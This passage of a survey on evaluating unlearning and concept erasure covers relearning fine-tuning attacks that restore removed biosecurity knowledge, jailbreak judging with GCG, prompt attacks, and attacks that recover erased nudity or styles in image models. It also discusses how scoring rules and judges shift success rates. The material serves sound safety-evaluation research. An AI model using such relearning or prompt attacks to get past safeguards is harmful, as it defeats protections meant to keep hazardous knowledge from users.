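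If Pease had attacked the original choice, the result would have depended entirely on whether a paper reported the final score or the increase. The final score would probably have been high, which would make RMU look very weak. But the score could rise by only 0.047, so reporting the increase could have made RMU look very strong. The replacement gave a more informative result. After fine-tuning on 1% of the TOFU authors, its average probability for the other forgotten authors rose from 0.001 to 0.260, while the same fine-tuning left the control near its starting value.

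### How developers choose a checkpoint

Researchers can choose the checkpoint before running any attack. For FRP, the main setting is the share of feed-forward weights set to zero. Raising it from 0.5% to 10% lowered extraction strength from 0.163 to 0.038, but also lowered utility from 0.544 to 0.143. Chen and colleagues chose 3%, the smallest share at which extraction strength roughly matched the control's while utility stayed above 0.4. Since this rule doesn't use attack results, the attack remains an independent test.

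Choosing a run by a combined score can select a poor model. Tang and Khanna combine a forgetting score and utility by taking their harmonic mean. When they varied the weight of their CLReg term, a weight of 1.0 gave the best combined score, 0.785, and a weight of 0.3 gave 0.766. But at the higher weight, the model's answers about forgotten authors were often repetitive nonsense. A gibberish classifier gave those answers an average probability of 0.585 of being clean text, compared with 0.887 at the lower weight. Tang and Khanna point out that nonsense also fails to reproduce the answer, so their forgetting score doesn't penalize it.

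Developers can instead choose the checkpoint that does best under attack. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) did this in *RepSelect* for their own method and five established ones. Their method is designed to confine weight changes to directions that matter for the forget set but not for related harmless text. They ran 30 trials per method, using an automated search to look for the settings that gave the lowest score after the attack. In each trial, they unlearned for up to ten epochs and attacked the last checkpoint that stayed within a fixed limit on damage.

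This gives the rival methods a fair chance, since their default settings may suit another purpose. It also avoids relying on scores from before the attack, which can be misleading. In early experiments, Sondej and colleagues found that longer unlearning runs made models forget more at first but resist attacks less well. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite with gradient ascent, where longer unlearning made keywords harder to recover, so the length of unlearning does not reliably predict robustness across methods.

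However, the chosen checkpoint may do well only against the attack used to select it. Sondej and colleagues ran a separate search, with five trials per method, for attacks that put examples of the forgotten material in the prompt. Their fine-tuning and prompting results may therefore come from different checkpoints. A developer can release only one model, and a method that does well in both tests may not have produced one that resists both attacks. This may matter little for RepSelect, which has few settings to tune, but it could matter more for the methods it is compared with.

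### Four ways to score one attack

The simplest rule is to report the score at the last step. This measures what a customer would get if they fine-tuned for a fixed time and then used whatever model resulted.

Sondej and colleagues report the highest score over ten epochs of relearning, which represents an attacker who tests the model repeatedly and keeps the best version. That attacker needs some way to recognise the best version, as does one who runs several seeds and keeps the best result.

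Tang and Khanna use the area under the recovery curve, or recovery AUC. If p₀ is the probability of the forgotten answers before the attack, pₜ is the probability at evaluation t, and p_FT is the probability in the model before unlearning, then

yₜ = (pₜ − p₀) / (p_FT − p₀)

recovery AUC = (1/n) × Σ (yₜ₋₁ + yₜ) / 2, summed over the n intervals between evaluations.

Each yₜ is a normalised recovery, and the AUC is roughly the average of yₜ over the attack. A lower AUC means that recovery was smaller or came later.

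Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, a software framework for testing safeguards on open-weight models, also include general ability:

tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

Safety is one minus accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, and capability is average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The framework measures both every 100 steps for 500 steps. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the length of the attack. Higher values are better, unlike with the other three scores. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state.

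The following figures are invented to show how the rules can give different results. Both methods start with 10% accuracy on the forgotten questions, and the original model scored 60%. Each cell gives accuracy on the forgotten questions, then capability.

| Step | Method A (invented) | Method B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.60 |
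| 300 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.60 |

The four rules then give:

| Rule | Method A | Method B | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.10 | 0.50 | A |
| Highest score | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| Recovery AUC | 0.35 | 0.40 | A |
| Safety × capability | 0.29 | 0.42 | B |

At step 100, an attacker has recovered everything method A removed, and the model still works fully. The score at the last step doesn't reflect this recovery, and the AUC obscures it by averaging over all steps. For a model that anyone can download, the highest score is the most relevant of the four because the attacker can stop at step 100.

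The safety-times-capability integral also puts B ahead, but for an unrelated reason. B leads only because method A's model loses capability later in the attack. If A's capability had stayed at 0.60 throughout, its integral would be 0.435, higher than B's, even though the attacker could still recover everything at step 100.

Tang and Khanna provide a real example of such a disagreement. CLReg cut SimNPO's recovery AUC by almost a third, but the recovery curves converge within 64 steps, the full length of the attack. Scoring only the last step would have shown little or no benefit. Both findings are correct because CLReg delays recovery without preventing it.

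The AUC also depends on when the tester evaluates the model. Tang and Khanna evaluate at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and give each of the seven intervals equal weight. The first eight steps therefore account for four sevenths of the score, although they are an eighth of the attack. For example, an invented curve with normalised recoveries of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at those steps has an AUC of 0.21 with this weighting, but 0.52 if every step of the attack counts equally. Two papers can therefore report values for "normalised area under the curve" that differ by more than a factor of two on identical data.

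Under rules that use the highest score, the result also depends on how often the tester evaluates the model. A tester who evaluates every 100 steps can miss a peak at step 40. Adding evaluations between those steps can raise the highest score but cannot lower it.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's results also show how much the integral depends on which measures go into it. TAR finished last of eleven models, scoring 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144. Safety of 0.917 means about 8% accuracy on the biosecurity questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model apparently often failed to choose an answer. A paper that reported only safety might have ranked it very highly.

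Multiplying by capability solves that problem, but the integral still doesn't measure recovery. A model can score well on safety because it never knew much about the subject. The two highest scores belong to Phi-3-Mini (0.358) and the small Qwen3 1.7B (0.334), neither of which has a special defence against fine-tuning.

Some of the gaps between scores are also too small to interpret. A Llama model trained to resist disturbances to its internal activations scored 0.321, while an undefended Llama model from a slightly later release scored 0.316. Halving the attack's batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models.

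### Choosing and reporting on the same questions

A tester also inflates the result by picking the best configuration and reporting its score on the questions used to pick it. Suppose someone tries 30 attack configurations on 100 questions, and every configuration has a true success rate of 40%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 30 will average about 50%. Using the same questions for every configuration makes the errors partly correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller.

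A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the configuration on one set of questions, the validation split, and reporting its score on a separate test set. Luck on the validation questions then doesn't inflate the reported score. The result is less precise, however, because dividing 100 questions in half raises the standard error to 6.9 points. Repeating the procedure with the halves swapped and averaging the two results can recover some of that precision.

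How close a limited search comes to the success rate of a full one depends on how the tester chooses the configurations. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that ten configurations chosen on a validation split reached on average 85% of the success rate of a full search over 96, while twenty random ones reached 60%.

A developer who chooses the checkpoint with the lowest score after an attack introduces the opposite bias, which makes the method look more robust. Sondej and colleagues keep the attack data separate from the test questions but list no further split for tuning, so the 30 trials apparently used the same questions as the published scores. For WMDP biosecurity, there were only 95 such questions.

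This is unlikely to explain why RepSelect performs best. The other methods had the same number of trials, and RepSelect reduced the score after attack at least four times as much as the best of them in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The absolute scores are probably somewhat too favourable, though. The error bars also make the methods look more consistent than they are, because they show the standard deviation of only the ten best runs.

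### Why both sides need a minimum utility

A broken unlearned model can look ideal if only its extraction strength is reported. Chen and colleagues' gradient ascent checkpoint had an extraction strength of 0.033, lower than that of the RMU, NPO and FRP checkpoints in the same experiment, but its utility was 0.000. The fine-tuning in the combined attack repaired the model, raising its utility to 0.601, but also brought back much of the forgotten material, raising its extraction strength to 0.486.

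A weaker attack may leave such a model broken, which makes it appear perfectly robust. In another test, Chen and colleagues removed the largest 3% of the feed-forward weights, regardless of their function. Extraction strength was 0.033 both before and after fine-tuning on the retain set, and utility never rose above 0.013. Chen and colleagues exclude models like this from their rankings.

Setting a minimum utility doesn't exclude a model that is still useful but has forgotten little or nothing. Chen and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lowered its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. After the attack, accuracy was 53.5%. Judged by the change during the attack, the noisy model was more robust than FRP, because its accuracy fell by 2.7 points and FRP's fell by 1.2. Its general knowledge was also better (74.0% on MMLU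 against 66.8%). An unlearned checkpoint therefore also needs to score below a set maximum, before the attack, on the content it was meant to forget, a condition that Pease's original RMU checkpoint would have failed.

The attacked checkpoint also needs a minimum utility, because a low score from a ruined model means the tester should try other attack settings. *TamperBench* (2026), another framework for testing safeguards, automates this. It searches through an attack's settings, 50 combinations in one example, and reports the most harmful result from a model whose general ability stays above a limit the user chooses.

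The right minimum for the model's remaining capability depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a few private records only needs a model that can repeat them. The minimum should be higher for an attacker who wants help applying dangerous knowledge, because that requires a model that can still reason.

The developer's limit on how far unlearning may change the model can affect a method's apparent strength just as much. Sondej and colleagues stop unlearning when the model's predictions on Wikipedia text differ from the original model's by more than a small, fixed amount (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01). Within that limit, RMU and NPO hardly reduced the probability of the WMDP biosecurity answers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Tamirisa and colleagues set no such limit, and their RMU model scored only 31.2% on those questions before any attack. A reader who didn't know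 about the limit might think that one team had implemented RMU badly.

Two checkpoints can meet the minimum and still differ in utility, which can exaggerate the gap between methods. In the main experiments, extraction strength rose about eleven times as much for RMU as for FRP (0.644 against 0.059), but RMU also had much higher utility (0.577 against 0.408). Chen and colleagues therefore varied the strength of both methods and compared checkpoints with similar utility. The rise for RMU was then about twice that for FRP at a utility of about 0.52 (0.304 against 0.156) and about three times at about 0.45 (0.228 against 0.075). FRP still did better at every utility level where both methods had checkpoints, but its advantage was much smaller than in the main experiments.

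## How do test questions and judges change the rate for language models?

The same attack on the same model checkpoint can appear to succeed or fail depending on how the tester marks the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, attacked an unlearned model with an optimised prompt and tested it on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The model scored 53.9%, not far below the original model's accuracy, when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When they checked what the model wrote, it scored 26.3%, and the attack had hardly helped.

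### Four letters or a written answer

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that the standard WMDP test counts the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, so the model never has to produce a letter. If the model gives B a probability of 0.4%, the other letters less, and a nonsense word 90%, the test records B, although a user would see nonsense.

Testers can also compare the options' full text, using the average log-probability per token so that short options have no automatic advantage. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks restored most of the lost accuracy when measured by comparing letters but not full text, particularly for NPO.

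The letter test can miss knowledge that a model still has. TAR-Bio-v1 scored near chance on plain questions but above 45% when it wrote full replies in its chat format. The test can also make a model look unlearned when it has only lost the ability to answer in the required form.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models fail to answer in this form. In tests of Zephyr-7B on the biosecurity questions, the RMU model's next token was one of the four letters only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers were correct. ELM, a method that trains a model to write about the forbidden subject as a novice would, gave one of the letters 90% of the time but averaged only about 30% accuracy.

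RMU's overall score was also about 30%, because Jang and colleagues gave every unreadable answer the 25% expected from guessing:

0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 25% = 31%.

RMU would have scored 16% if unreadable answers had been marked as wrong, as Qi and colleagues did in the TAR re-evaluation. Depending only on how those answers are scored, RMU looks either about as thorough as ELM or much more thorough. The 40% accuracy on readable answers is not a good estimate of the RMU model's knowledge either, since the questions it still answers with a letter may be the ones that unlearning affected least.

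Jang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a broken answer format rarely hides knowledge in unlearned models. For most unlearning methods, accuracy based on letter probabilities closely followed accuracy based on the printed letter. Small classifiers trained to read answers from the RMU model's internal states also found nothing useful. This is reasonable evidence, but both accuracy scores depend on letters, so their agreement can't rule out knowledge that appears only when a model answers in a written sentence.

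### Twelve methods in both formats

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared the two formats more widely in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a benchmark study for a February 2027 conference. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biosecurity texts as the forget set. They marked free text with an entailment score, which is the share of questions for which a second model decides that the answer implies the correct one. Each prompt included two worked examples showing the expected answer format, so that fewer answers would fail on format alone.

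They repeated the marking with three judges. The table includes two methods based on refusals. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the real answer, and IDK+AP trains it to say it doesn't know while preserving its other answers.

| Method | Smaller entailment model | Larger entailment model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
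| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| TAR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three judges rank the methods in the same order, but the gap between ELM and DPO is 0.14 with either entailment model and 0.06 with GPT-4o-mini.

In multiple choice, NPO scored 28% and RMU 27%, so the two methods look equally successful. Their free-text scores differ by a factor of eight in NPO's favor, but much of that difference may come from NPO's damage to the model's writing rather than more thorough unlearning. On a sample question, both models chose the same wrong letter. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment, while the RMU model wrote a vague, irrelevant sentence.

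Fan and colleagues found a similar contrast in the scores that the models assign to possible next tokens. NPO lowered the scores of all four answer letters to similar values, far below those of the nonsense tokens that scored highest. RMU kept the scores close to the original model's but changed how the four letters ranked.

RMU's 0.16 isn't clear evidence of surviving knowledge, though. The original model's written answer to the sample question began with "B.", which suggests that the models could see the answer options. If so, a model that copied an option at random would score about 0.25.

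A second experiment, on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, separates lost knowledge from lost ability more clearly. Each figure is a percentage of correct answers:

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, after unlearning | 36 | 32 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72 | 76 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0 | 90 |
| WMDP, after fine-tuning on school arithmetic | 60 | 32 |
| WMDP, after fine-tuning on the forget set | 69 | 79 |

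The multiple-choice tests in the first two rows show little difference between the methods. But NPO had destroyed the model's ability to work through arithmetic problems, and fine-tuning on such problems raised the model's WMDP score from 36% to 60%. Arithmetic problems don't teach hazardous biology, so much of the "forgotten" knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning didn't raise the RMU model's score, although that model recovered even more than the NPO model after training on the forget set.

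### Which questions, and what counts as answering them

A test question can only measure unlearning if the method tried to remove its answer. *SHRED* (2026) checks this for WMDP by taking the longer words in each correct answer and searching for them in the forget set, the texts supplied for unlearning. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model that still answers a cybersecurity question correctly after unlearning may therefore be using knowledge that was never in the forget set. Keeping such questions in the test raises the score before any attack and leaves less room for recovery.

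Questions can also contain clues to their answers. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy on the other authors improved significantly, even though it could not have known anything about them. It had presumably learned a pattern in how the questions were written. A relearning attack that trains on multiple-choice questions can therefore raise the score without recovering any knowledge, even if the attack data and the test cover different people.

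Recovery also depends on how many facts a question combines. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares single-hop questions, which ask for one fact, with multi-hop questions, which require the model to connect several. In most of the models it covers, recovery was higher on multi-hop questions for five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The proposed explanation is that unlearning blocks the direct route to a fact but leaves its connections to other facts largely intact. If so, a test that asks only single-hop questions would understate what an attacker can recover.

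Even with identical questions, the rule for success can reverse a comparison. Feng and colleagues looked for the shortest addition to a prompt that would draw out the right answer, and counted a success when it was shorter than a set limit. They tried three definitions of "the right answer" on Zephyr-7B:

| What the model must do | Effect of unlearning on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Rank the correct letter above the other three | Small drop with both RMU and NPO |
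| Rank the correct letter above every other token | Large drop with both |
| Write out the correct answer | Drop with RMU on biosecurity and cybersecurity, but usually a rise with NPO |

The large drop in the second row is consistent with a model that still ranks the letters much as before but is now more likely to output something else. A paper that used only the last rule might conclude that NPO had made the knowledge easier to extract.

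### Testing the scores themselves

To check which scores are reliable, a researcher needs models already known to have or lack the facts being tested. Dorna and colleagues built 60 such models for OpenUnlearning. Thirty were trained on the facts to be forgotten about the TOFU authors, written as original answers, paraphrases or biographies. The other thirty were not, but some of them were trained on false answers or biographies of real celebrities, so that a score couldn't separate the two groups by the style of the training data alone.

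They call a score faithful if it is higher for models that know the facts. They measure faithfulness by the area under the ROC curve, which here equals the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores above a randomly chosen model without it. A perfect score would get 1, and one that does no better than chance would get 0.5.

A robust score should not report successful forgetting that a small change to the model then undoes. Dorna and colleagues made two such changes to unlearned models and computed

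robustness to relearning = (rise for the retain-only model) / (rise for the unlearned model)

robustness to quantization = (score before) / (score after),

with a maximum of 1 in each case. Quantization stores the weights with less precision, here 4 bits each, which can't add knowledge. To illustrate the first ratio, fine-tuning on forget data raised extraction strength by 0.017 for Chen and colleagues' control and by 0.315 for their RMU model. The ratio is 0.05, which means that the low score before the attack was a poor guide to what the RMU model still held.

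Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility or had not forgotten enough by the score in question. They then combined the results using harmonic means, so a score can't make up for failing one test by doing well on another. These are five of the twelve scores:

| Score | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
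| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly. The truth ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one.

Extraction strength ranks first overall, but the best metric depends on the purpose. Anyone judging an unlearned model without attacking it needs a robust score. Faithfulness matters more once the attack has been run, because the main question is then whether the attacked model has the knowledge. The truth ratio ranks first on faithfulness, but with thirty models in each group, its lead of 0.03 is no larger than the likely sampling error.

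ROUGE is less faithful because it measures shared wording. An answer about an author's birthplace can repeat most of the expected sentence but name the wrong city. Small differences in attack results that rely on ROUGE, such as those of Yin and colleagues, therefore call for caution.

Rankings of unlearning methods also depend on how researchers combine the scores. GradDiff, which adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent, came last of eight methods when Dorna and colleagues combined forgetting, privacy and utility, but first when they left privacy out. All of this work used TOFU and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so a different score could be best for hazardous knowledge in a larger model.

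### Eight judges, one set of answers

Extraction strength needs no judge because it compares tokens with a known answer, but open-ended replies have to be judged. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacks that try to make language models produce harmful text. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate, but only five of the 76 had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

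Wan and colleagues then ran eight automatic judges on identical outputs. They used the token-search attack GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 520 harmful requests each. One of them also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand, using written criteria. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks according to five of the judges and the human:

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
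| Human | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria, yes or no | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Llama-3 is the more robust model according to the HarmBench classifier and the less robust according to OpenAI Moderation, but the human labels show no significant difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes against Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's replies. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and were apparently flagged because they mentioned the weapon.

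The HarmBench difference is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the two models are within one point of each other under six of the eight judges. Wan and colleagues also used a much stronger attack that removes a model's tendency to refuse, and it scored higher than GCG under every judge. The choice of judge therefore matters most when rates are low and the models are similar.

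The cutoff for counting an attack as a success can matter as much as the judge. With one prompt, GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only ratings of 5 gave 1.3% from the same judgments.

This study covers harmful requests in general, not unlearning, but it is directly relevant to the attacks on RepNoise, which protects refusals. Judges should disagree less when the aim is to recover a removed fact, because they usually have a correct answer to compare with and don't have to decide what is harmful. Fan and colleagues' three judges did rank the methods in the same order.

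Cutoffs also affect the success rate in unlearning, and here too a judge can make more mistakes with one model's style of reply than with another's. Searching for refusal phrases would be a particularly bad way to judge an unlearned model. The NPO model's nonsense contains no refusal, so the search would count it as a successful attack.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Suppose an attack truly succeeds in a share p of cases. The judge recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures. Real successes then contribute s × p to the published rate and failures contribute f × (1 − p), so

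observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

With a true rate of 10% and s = 0.9, a judge with f = 0.2 gives a measured rate of 0.09 + 0.18 = 27%, while a judge with f = 0.02 gives 0.09 + 0.018 = 10.8%. False alarms raise the measured rate so much here because there are nine failures for every success. When an attack nearly always works, missed successes affect it more than false alarms do.

Guessing on a four-option test is a special case in which a model is always right when it knows the answer (s = 1) and right a quarter of the time when it doesn't (f = 0.25). An accuracy of 40% then means that the model knows 20% of the answers.

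Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

For the judge that reported 27%, the corrected rate is (0.27 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 10%. If s and f are the same for two models, the observed difference between the models is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). The judge shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it, as long as s is larger than f. Normalised recovery then needs no correction for the judge, for the same reason that it needs none for guessing.

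All of this fails if s and f differ between models. Wan and colleagues publish counts detailed enough to calculate both for each model. The "corrected" column uses the formula with one s and one f per judge, estimated from both models together, as a tester might after hand-checking a mixed sample of replies.

| Judge and model | s | f | Observed | Corrected | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
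| HarmBench, Llama-2 | 0.77 | 0.012 | 4.4% | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| HarmBench, Llama-3 | 0.38 | 0.000 | 1.9% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Moderation, Llama-2 | 0.32 | 0.022 | 3.5% | −4.8% | 4.2% |
| Moderation, Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.069 | 7.7% | 14.0% | 5.0% |

The correction makes every comparison worse. It widens the false gap between the models from 2.5 to 4.5 points with the HarmBench classifier and produces a negative success rate with OpenAI Moderation. The values of s are rough because they are estimated from 22 real successes for Llama-2 and 26 for Llama-3, but 0.77 and 0.38 still differ by about three standard errors.

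*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the same problem more broadly. Judges that work on one model's replies become less accurate on replies from other models and defences, and their accuracy also depends on the combination of attack and model. One difficulty it considers is that attacks can produce distorted text.

Unlearning makes such differences likely, because some methods leave a model fluent and others leave it producing nonsense. Suppose an attack recovers 10% of answers from each of two unlearned models, and the judge has f = 0.02 for the fluent one and f = 0.2 for the garbled one. The published rates would be 10.8% and 27%, so the garbled model would look much less secure. Correcting its rate with the fluent model's error rates would give 28%, which is even further from the true 10%.

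The error rates can also change during an attack. Fine-tuning often repairs a damaged model's writing, so f may be high before the attack and low afterwards. The errors no longer cancel in normalised recovery, so the attack will seem to have recovered less than it did.

A tester can deal with this by labelling a separate sample of replies for each model, before and after the attack, but small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If f is about 0.2 and the tester estimates it from 100 failures, the uncertainty in f alone puts a margin of about ±10 points on a corrected rate of 10%. With f near 0.02, the margin is about ±3 points, so finding a judge with few false alarms helps more than correcting a poor one.

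## How do image classifiers and thresholds change the rate?

Researchers usually use a classifier to decide whether an erased image model's output shows the erased concept, such as nudity, a church or Van Gogh's style. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the results of one attack on ESD in two ways. The attack success rate was 76.1% with a standard nudity detector and 5.6% with a stricter rule that counts only images with recognisable explicit anatomy.

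### What counts as a nude picture, a church or a Van Gogh

The standard detector, NudeNet, looks for parts of the body. For each part it finds, it gives a label, such as "exposed belly", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The tester chooses a list of labels and a threshold, and an image counts as nude if

highest confidence among the listed labels ≥ threshold.

On a fixed set of images, raising the threshold can only lower the rate, and adding labels can only raise it. How much the rate changes depends on how many images score close to the threshold.

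Three other papers from 2026 show how much the rules vary. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an erasure method called CeFlune. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents another, TICoE, which learns from example images as well as text. The method in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on pairs of unsafe and safe versions of the same picture.

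| Source | Nudity | Artist's style |
|---|---|---|
| CeFlune team | NudeNet above 0.45 for any of nine body parts | Artist among the classifier's top ten guesses |
| TICoE team | NudeNet at 0.6 for any of the same nine parts | A pretrained style classifier |
| Xiang and colleagues, main results | Two questions to a vision-language model, with NudeNet at 0.70 for doubtful cases | Artist is the classifier's first guess |
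| Xiang and colleagues, comparison | NudeNet at 0.45 | |
| Kim and colleagues | ImageGuard, with NudeNet as a second score | |

The nine parts are female and male breasts, female and male genitalia, buttocks, anus, feet, belly and armpits. A picture of a man in swimming trunks or a woman in sandals can therefore count as nude. This matters most for a model that has learned to generate lightly dressed people, because a bare foot can make it fail the test even if it never produces explicit nudity.

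The effect of the threshold also depends on which body parts are on the list. Suppose NudeNet gives an image a score of 0.65 for an exposed belly and 0.50 for an exposed female breast (invented figures). With all nine parts on the list, the image counts as nude at a threshold of either 0.45 or 0.6. If the tester removes feet, belly and armpits from the list, the image counts as nude only at 0.45.

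For artistic style, the main choice is how many guesses the classifier gets. Xiang and colleagues use a classifier that chooses among 129 styles, so a random ranking would put Van Gogh first 0.8% of the time and in the top ten 7.8% of the time. If a top-ten ranking is enough, a picture that only faintly resembles his work can easily count as a Van Gogh. Without any attack, the ESD model still produced images that counted as Van Gogh for 10% of Van Gogh prompts in the CeFlune team's test, which uses the top ten, and for 2% in *VisualErase*, which uses the first guess. The prompts also differed, so the number of guesses may not explain the whole gap.

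Object classifiers have to pick from a fixed list of classes even when none of them fits. Xiang and colleagues tried to erase the tench, a freshwater fish, and found that their classifier often gave that label to fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish. They published example pictures but no success rate. The TICoE team used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as the classifier and reported a 64% success rate for tench in an attack on ESD.

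Face recognition has the same problem. A celebrity detector classified eight attack images from Xiang and colleagues' own model as Taylor Swift, although the researchers say none of them looks like her. They did not correct the published rates for the three attacks that produced these images, which are 4%, 4% and 8%.

A classifier's mistakes add up when an attack gets many tries per prompt. The CeFlune team also developed an attack, IVO, that adjusts the noise from which an image model starts. It generates 30 candidate images for each prompt and succeeds if the classifier detects the concept in any of them. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2% of images, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one of 30 candidates

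1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%

of the time. The candidates for a prompt resemble one another, so the real inflation should be smaller. IVO's images also matched their prompts better than those of the four attacks it competed with, which suggests that many of its successes are genuine. But two attacks with different numbers of candidates would not have comparable rates even if they used the same classifier and threshold.

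### The same images under two rules

Xiang and colleagues wrote their stricter rule because NudeNet kept flagging censored or harmless pictures. They count an attack as successful only if female breasts, genitalia, the anus or bare buttocks are recognisable. Underwear, a male chest or a suggestive pose is not enough. The attack fails if clothing, cropping or strong blur hides the relevant area.

To apply this definition, they ask LlavaGuard, a vision-language model built for safety checks, one question about anatomy and one about the whole composition. For each question, they compute

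margin = score for "yes" − score for "no".

An image counts if its anatomy margin is at least 1.0, its composition margin is at least about 1.64, and either its anatomy margin reaches 2.5 or NudeNet's confidence is at least 70%. The scores are logarithmic, so "yes" is about 2.7 times as probable as "no" at a margin of 1.0 and about 12 times as probable at 2.5.

The table gives results for two attacks as percentages. UnlearnDiffAtk uses the model's weights to search for a few tokens to put in front of the prompt. TINA+ recovers the concept without text. Among the unlearning methods, AdvUnlearn and STEREO train the model against adversarial prompts, and SalUn changes only the weights that matter most to the concept.

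| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet | UnlearnDiffAtk, strict rule | TINA+, NudeNet | TINA+, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 39.8 | 100.0 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 76.1 | 5.6 | 86.4 | 39.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 44.9 |
| STEREO | 25.4 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| SalUn | 13.4 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 30.5 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

Under UnlearnDiffAtk, VisualErase ranks only fourth in robustness among nine erasure methods when measured with NudeNet, but it ties for first with STEREO and SalUn under the strict rule. VisualErase therefore benefits from a rule written by its own developers. Its result under TINA+ is more convincing because it ranks first by a wide margin under both rules.

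When prompted for nudity, the VisualErase model sometimes draws a blur or a censor-like texture over the body. The strict rule counts strong blur as successful erasure, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent explicit pictures. A tester who wanted to know whether the model still represents naked bodies internally might count the same pictures differently.

To reduce bias, Xiang and colleagues hid from the evaluator which model or attack had produced each image, and they used the same thresholds for every method. They chose those thresholds using 83 labelled images, on which the rule found 15 of the 19 explicit images and flagged none of the other 64. The rule would probably do somewhat worse on images that weren't used for tuning. Even with a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, it would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 64 images.

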